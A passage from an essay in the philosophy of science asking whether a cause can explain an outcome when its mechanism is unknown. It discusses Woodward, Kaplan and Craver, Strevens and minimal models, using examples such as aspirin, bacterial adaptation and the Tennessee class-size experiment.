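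The arrhythmia trial raised the same problem. Its patients had all had heart attacks, and *Preliminary report* warned that nobody knew whether the results applied to other patients. Guidelines nevertheless came to advise against flecainide for people with many other heart conditions, such as thickened heart muscle. Two recent reviews, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, object that no direct evidence supported extending the advice to these patients. The first review attributes the extra deaths to scarred heart muscle and a remaining shortage of blood to the heart. If that is right, the drug may be safer for patients who have neither. But doctors have been wrong before about how flecainide would affect survival, so this account of the mechanism is a better reason to run a new trial than to prescribe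 the drug to these patients without one.

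## Can a cause explain an outcome when its mechanism is unknown?

People took aspirin for headaches for about 70 years before John Vane discovered, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Woodward's theory implies that "she took an aspirin" still explained why a headache went away, because people knew that the headache would otherwise have continued. If an explanation needed a mechanism, that statement would have explained nothing until 1971, although everyone agreed that aspirin worked. Learning the mechanism improves such an explanation if the new details make a difference to the outcome. Some philosophers of neuroscience seem to require more, but mainly for explanations of how a system works.

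### What would have happened without the aspirin

Suppose Sara had a headache, took an aspirin and felt better because of it. On Woodward's account, a cause explains an outcome to the extent that we can use it to work out what would have happened if things had been different. Without the aspirin, Sara would still have had a headache. She would have recovered even if the packet had been a different colour, so the colour doesn't explain her recovery.

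Vane found that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that make nerves more sensitive to pain. It does this by disabling an enzyme. Someone who knows these steps can answer more questions about Sara's headache:

| What if Sara had … | Knowing only that aspirin relieves headaches | Knowing the steps |
|---|---|---|
| taken nothing? | It would have continued | It would have continued |
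| taken another drug that disables the same enzyme? | No answer | It would probably have gone |
| taken aspirin, but received prostaglandins by injection? | No answer | It would probably have continued |

Knowing the steps by which a pill works makes its effect less puzzling, but a false story could do that too, so the feeling of understanding can't be what makes one explanation deeper than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward and Hitchcock proposed in 2003 to measure an explanation's depth by how many what-if questions about the outcome it answers.

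In Galileo's law of falling bodies, for example, the speed of a dropped ball is *gt*, where *t* is the time and *g* is about 9.8 metres per second squared, so after two seconds the ball is falling at 19.6 metres per second. In Newton's theory, *g* depends on the mass of the Earth and the distance from its centre, so we can also work out that a ball dropped from 6,400 kilometres up, twice as far from the centre, would reach only 4.9 metres per second in the same time. Newton's explanation is deeper because it includes more of what the speed depends on. Applying to more systems wouldn't by itself make it deeper, as the example of the single spring showed.

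Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, doubts that this measure can ever favour an explanation in terms of larger things, such as cells or people, over one in terms of physics. A complete list of the molecules in Sara's body would answer every question that "she took an aspirin" answers, and many more, but nobody thinks doctors should give such lists.

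Woodward's answer is that once we know the larger-scale facts, the finer ones may make no further difference. In the bracket workshop, if steel and brass brackets both take three screws, we can work out the number of screws from the total number of brackets, without knowing how many are brass. In real systems this is usually only approximately true. Woodward's answer also shows only that we lose little by omitting the detail, but Franklin-Hall's problem was to say why the shorter explanation is sometimes better.

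### Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement

Neuroscientists often describe the brain with equations that fit its behaviour well without representing any of its parts. Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that such a model has explanatory force only if we can plausibly match it to the mechanism behind the behaviour. Its variables must correspond to the mechanism's parts, their properties and activities, or their organisation, and the dependences among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the parts. The two-equation model of the lac operon meets this requirement because cells contain a repressor that blocks the genes, but the single equation from aspirin to relief does not, because it leaves out all the steps between them.

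Woodward and the philosopher Michael Rescorla took this requirement to mean that citing a cause explains an outcome only if one also describes the mechanism. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) reply that this is a misreading, because the requirement applies to constitutive explanations, which are about how a system works, and an etiological explanation can simply cite a cause.

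They illustrate the difference with a girl who heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. At constant pressure, the volume of a gas is proportional to its temperature above absolute zero. To add some figures, suppose the balloon holds 3 litres at 300 degrees on this scale and bursts at 3.5 litres. Heating it to 360 degrees would expand it to 3.6 litres, so it pops. At 330 degrees it would have reached only 3.3 litres and would not have popped. The heating explains the pop, and we can show this without mentioning molecules.

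But the gas law can't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only describes the expansion precisely. Siegel and Craver compare citing the law to explaining a sleeping pill's effect by its "dormitive virtue", which means its power to make people sleep. To explain the expansion, we have to describe what the molecules do.

The same division applies to aspirin. Taking an aspirin explains why Sara's headache went away, but the fact that aspirin relieves headaches doesn't explain why it does. Woodward could accept both claims, so the two sides agree more on this point than their long dispute suggests.

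Rescorla's own example is similar. Some psychologists model perception as a calculation that combines what reaches the eye with expectations from experience. For example, most people expect light to come from above, so they tend to see a disc with a bright top as a bump and one with a bright bottom as a hollow. If a person's expectation had been different, they might have seen a hollow where they saw a bump. The expectation therefore explains what they saw, even though researchers are still working out how neurons store it.

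A nerve signal is a harder case because the best-known equations for it seem to explain how the cell works. These equations, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, describe how sodium and potassium currents through the cell's membrane depend on the voltage across it. Hodgkin and Huxley fitted parts of the model to measurements and did not know what the channels that carry these currents were made of or how they opened. Craver therefore considers the model an incomplete sketch of a mechanism. In *Causes without Mechanisms*, Weber (2008) argues that the model still explains the signal because its generalisations hold under intervention and each can change without the others changing. He thinks this is so despite the fitting and some false assumptions about the mechanism.

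The equations explain a good deal about the signal, because we can use them to calculate how it would change if somebody reduced the sodium outside the cell. They don't explain why a change in voltage opens a channel. They also meet a modest version of the mapping requirement, since the two currents they describe are real parts of the process.

### How much detail is enough?

Many readers thought that Kaplan and Craver wanted as much detail as possible. Ross (2014) criticised their account in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, taking it to imply that a model explains more as it includes more relevant details. Craver and Kaplan answered this kind of criticism in 2020. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold only that some details are necessary, and deny that more are always better. They say that a *complete* account would include everything relevant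 in the mechanism and nothing irrelevant, but an incomplete one can still explain.

We still need a way to decide which details are relevant. The exact forces between atoms make some difference to almost everything that happens in a cell, yet biologists rarely include them. Michael Strevens has proposed a rule for removing such details. We start with a description of the causes that is full enough to imply the outcome. Then we delete each item, or make it vaguer, as long as what remains still implies the outcome in a way that follows the causal process.

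Suppose a grey stone weighing 0.2 kilograms hits a window at 15 metres per second and shatters it. The stone's momentum is 0.2 × 15 = 3 units, and any stone with a momentum above 1 would have broken this window. We can drop the colour and replace the weight and speed with "a momentum above 1", and the description still implies that the window shattered. But to explain why the glass flew four metres, we would need a more exact figure for the momentum.

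Unlike Woodward's measure, Strevens' rule gives a reason to prefer the shorter explanation. Someone who hears the stone's exact speed may think that a slightly slower stone would not have broken the window. Leaving out the exact speed shows that it made no difference to whether the window broke.

Bacterial swimming is a real case in which one detail improves an explanation and another doesn't. A bacterium such as *E. coli* alternates between swimming straight and tumbling in a random direction. If the level of a chemical that attracts it suddenly rises, the bacterium tumbles less for a while, then returns to its usual rate even though the level stays high. This is perfect adaptation, as in the bath whose outflow returned to its old level, and it lets the bacterium respond to the next change.

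How often a bacterium tumbles depends on how many of its receptors are active. An enzyme called CheR attaches small chemical tags to the receptors, which makes them more active, and another enzyme removes the tags. Woodward discusses a model that Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler published in 1997, in which CheR works at a constant rate but the other enzyme removes tags only from active receptors. In simplified form:

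Change in tags = r − b × Active

Here *r* is the rate at which CheR adds tags, *b* measures how fast the other enzyme works, and *Active* is the number of active receptors. Tags stop accumulating when *Active* equals r/b, which is 20 receptors if r is 10 and b is 0.5. Suppose the attractant reduces the number to 8. The cell now removes only 4 tags a second but still adds 10, so tags build up and the number of active receptors rises back to 20. The return is exact because the amount of attractant doesn't affect r/b.

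This explanation is better because it specifies that the second enzyme acts only on active receptors. If the enzyme removed tags from all receptors at the same rate, a fall in activity would not slow the removal, and nothing in the model would restore the old rate of tumbling. Someone who knew only that bacteria adapt could not have worked this out.

Suppose a researcher measures CheR in one bacterium and finds twice the usual amount, so that r is 20. This bacterium settles at 40 active receptors instead of 20, but it still returns exactly to its original level after a change in the attractant, as it would for a wide range of values of r. The measurement therefore doesn't help explain why the bacterium adapts, although it would explain why this bacterium tumbles more than its neighbours.

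Biologists could not have known in advance that the amount of CheR was irrelevant to adaptation. In a rival model, adaptation requires a precise balance between the enzymes, so even a modest change in the amount of CheR would disrupt it. If that model had been right, the amount of CheR would have belonged in the explanation, but experiments supported Barkai and Leibler's model instead.

### Networks and minimal models

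In some explanations, nearly everything about the parts is irrelevant. Ecologists study how well a community of species survives extinctions by drawing a network that links any two species that affect each other. If nine species are linked only to a tenth and one of the ten dies out at random, the rest stay connected nine times in ten, because only the loss of the central species would separate them. If the same ten species formed a chain, the rest would stay connected only two times in ten, when the lost species was at one end.

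The pattern of links explains the difference. Without knowing which species eats which, we can say what would happen if somebody added or removed a link. Woodward argues that such explanations meet his what-if test, although he prefers not to call them mechanistic. In a typical machine, by contrast, rearranging the parts would ruin the result.

Kaplan and Craver can accept this example too, because their requirement covers organisation as well as parts, and the links in the network stand for real effects of one species on another. Siegel and Craver say the same about network models of how people recall a whole memory from a fragment. A model that only reproduces the right outputs doesn't explain how memory works, but one whose organisation matches the brain's partly explains it, even if it leaves out most facts about neurons.

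*Minimal models* are a harder case for their view. Robert Batterman and others use the term for models that explain why very different systems behave alike. As some magnets warm towards a critical temperature, their magnetism fades to nothing. The difference in density between a liquid and its vapour in a sealed container also fades to nothing as they warm towards their own critical temperature. In both cases, halving the remaining distance to the critical temperature reduces the quantity by about a fifth. Physicists can show that this pattern depends on features such as the number of dimensions of space and the symmetry of the system, but not on the details of the atoms.

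A fuller description of the atoms in a magnet wouldn't help explain why a fluid follows the same pattern. Ross finds a similar case in neuroscience, where one simple model can represent neurons that have different channels but begin to fire in the same way. She concludes that the mechanists' framework can't accommodate this explanation. Her conclusion is still under discussion.

It seems to me a mistake to treat such cases as showing that mechanisms don't matter. 

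Physicists have to start from models that include the details of individual systems to prove that those details don't affect the pattern the systems share. But once they have proved this, they can explain the pattern without describing how any one system works.

Minimal models also raise a problem for Strevens. His rule for removing detail seems to favor them, but he also requires the processes that an explanation covers to be similar in terms of fundamental physics. Without this condition, the rule would allow "a stone or a sonic boom" to replace "a stone" in explaining why a window shattered, because the phrase is vaguer but still implies the outcome. Magnets and fluids don't obviously meet the condition. Neither do lions hunting zebras and spiders catching flies, although biologists apply the same predator and prey equations to both.

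Strevens answers that scientists may take part of a causal story for granted and explain only the rest, but he thinks the explanation is less deep until someone fills in the missing part. Angela Potochnik objects that the biologists who use these equations seem quite satisfied with them. By Woodward's measure, the equations explain a change in the number of zebras equally well whether or not they also apply to spiders. Strevens is still right that it is surprising when such different systems behave alike, and that this needs its own explanation.

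### Where explanations stop

Broadbent argued that researchers could never establish a cause if they first had to identify its mechanism, because the mechanism contains further causes. Requiring mechanisms in explanations could lead to a similar regress. Suppose that aspirin can't explain Sara's recovery until we know how it works, and we learn that it disables an enzyme. By the same reasoning, disabling the enzyme can't explain her recovery until we know how aspirin does that. It attaches a small group of atoms that blocks the enzyme's working part, but we could then ask why those atoms attach.

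If people have explained anything, some causes must explain outcomes without a known mechanism. If a cause could explain an outcome only when its mechanism was known, the causes within that mechanism would need known mechanisms too, and so on. If this series ended, it would end in fundamental physics, where there is no further mechanism to find. The last causes would then explain nothing, and neither would anything that depended on them. If the series never ended, no explanation would ever be finished.

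A defender of mechanisms could reply that we need only go down one level, from the aspirin to the enzyme. But then the enzyme explains Sara's recovery even though we may not know how aspirin disables it, and it is hard to see why aspirin couldn't explain the recovery in the same way. Machamer and colleagues say that descriptions of mechanisms stop at parts and activities that scientists in a field accept as unproblematic. This is a fair description of what scientists do, though what a field finds unproblematic could be a matter of habit.

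How far an explanation has to go depends on the question. If we ask why Sara's headache went away, we can stop at the aspirin. If we ask why aspirin relieves headaches, we have to mention the enzyme it disables, and if we ask why it disables that enzyme, we have to describe the atoms. Each answer is complete enough for its own question, though each raises another that we may or may not want to ask.

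A more detailed cause can even explain an outcome less well. Elliott Sober suggested that the particular carcinogens in smoke explain lung cancer more deeply than smoking does. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any one carcinogen makes a difference to only some cases. Suppose that smoking causes 100 cases in a city and that one chemical is responsible for 40 of them. We should cite smoking to explain why the city has 100 extra cases, and the chemical to explain why a filter that removes it prevented 40.

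Stephen Yablo's idea that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect makes this more precise. In his example, a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet triangle. "The triangle was scarlet" is true but too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. "The triangle was red" includes just what made the difference. Philosophers developed this idea for causes and effects, and Siegel and Craver regard it as an open question whether it also works for explaining a whole by its parts.

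### Small classes in Tennessee

Social scientists have a similar dispute. In a 2010 review, *Causal Mechanisms in the Social Sciences*, the sociologist Peter Hedström and the philosopher Petri Ylikoski argued for explanations that show how a social outcome comes about. A statistical link between, say, parents' class and children's education does not show the process that connects them. Hedström and Ylikoski want sociologists to explain that process by describing what people do, why they do it and how their actions combine. Computer simulations can help check whether those actions would together produce the outcome.

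An experiment on class sizes in Tennessee shows what explaining an outcome without knowing the mechanism would involve. Starting in 1985, schools randomly assigned young children to small classes of 13 to 17 pupils or regular classes of 22 to 25. About 11,600 children took part over four years. The economist Alan Krueger reported in 1999 that small classes raised test scores by about four percentile points in a child's first year and by about one more point in each later year.

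The small classes explain why these children did better, since their scores would on average have been lower in regular classes. But the experiment didn't settle how small classes help. Teachers may have given each child more attention, or there may have been fewer interruptions. In 2001, the economist Edward Lazear modeled how class size affects interruptions. If each child behaves well 98% of the time, independently of the others, a class of 15 is free of interruptions 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 74% of the time, and a class of 23 only 0.98²³ ≈ 63% of the time. If each child behaves well 99% of the time, the figures are 86% and 79%.

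If this is how small classes help, they should help less in schools where children already behave well, because the gain there is 7 points instead of 11. This prediction could not have been worked out from the average effect in Tennessee. Hedström and Ylikoski are therefore right that a mechanism would improve the explanation, and only a mechanism would answer the question of how class size affects learning.

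The philosopher Julian Reiss argued in 2007 that social scientists have many aims besides this kind of explanation, such as describing, predicting and controlling events, and that knowledge of mechanisms often contributes little to them. In *Causal Mechanisms: Yes, But…* (2010), the political scientist John Gerring took a more moderate position, encouraging researchers to study mechanisms where they can but denying that good causal research always requires it. A social cause may act in many ways at once, and testing each of them may be much harder than showing that the cause has an effect. If researchers had to supply a mechanism every time, they might add plausible but untested stories.

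California's experience partly supports both sides. In 1996 the state began paying schools to reduce their early classes to 20 pupils or fewer. Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin found in 2009 that smaller classes raised scores, but that schools had to hire many teachers without experience or full certification, which reduced the benefit. Officials who believed that small classes work by giving children more of a good teacher's attention might have asked who would teach the new classes. But to answer, they needed to know how many qualified teachers were available in California, which they could not have found in any study of how children learn.
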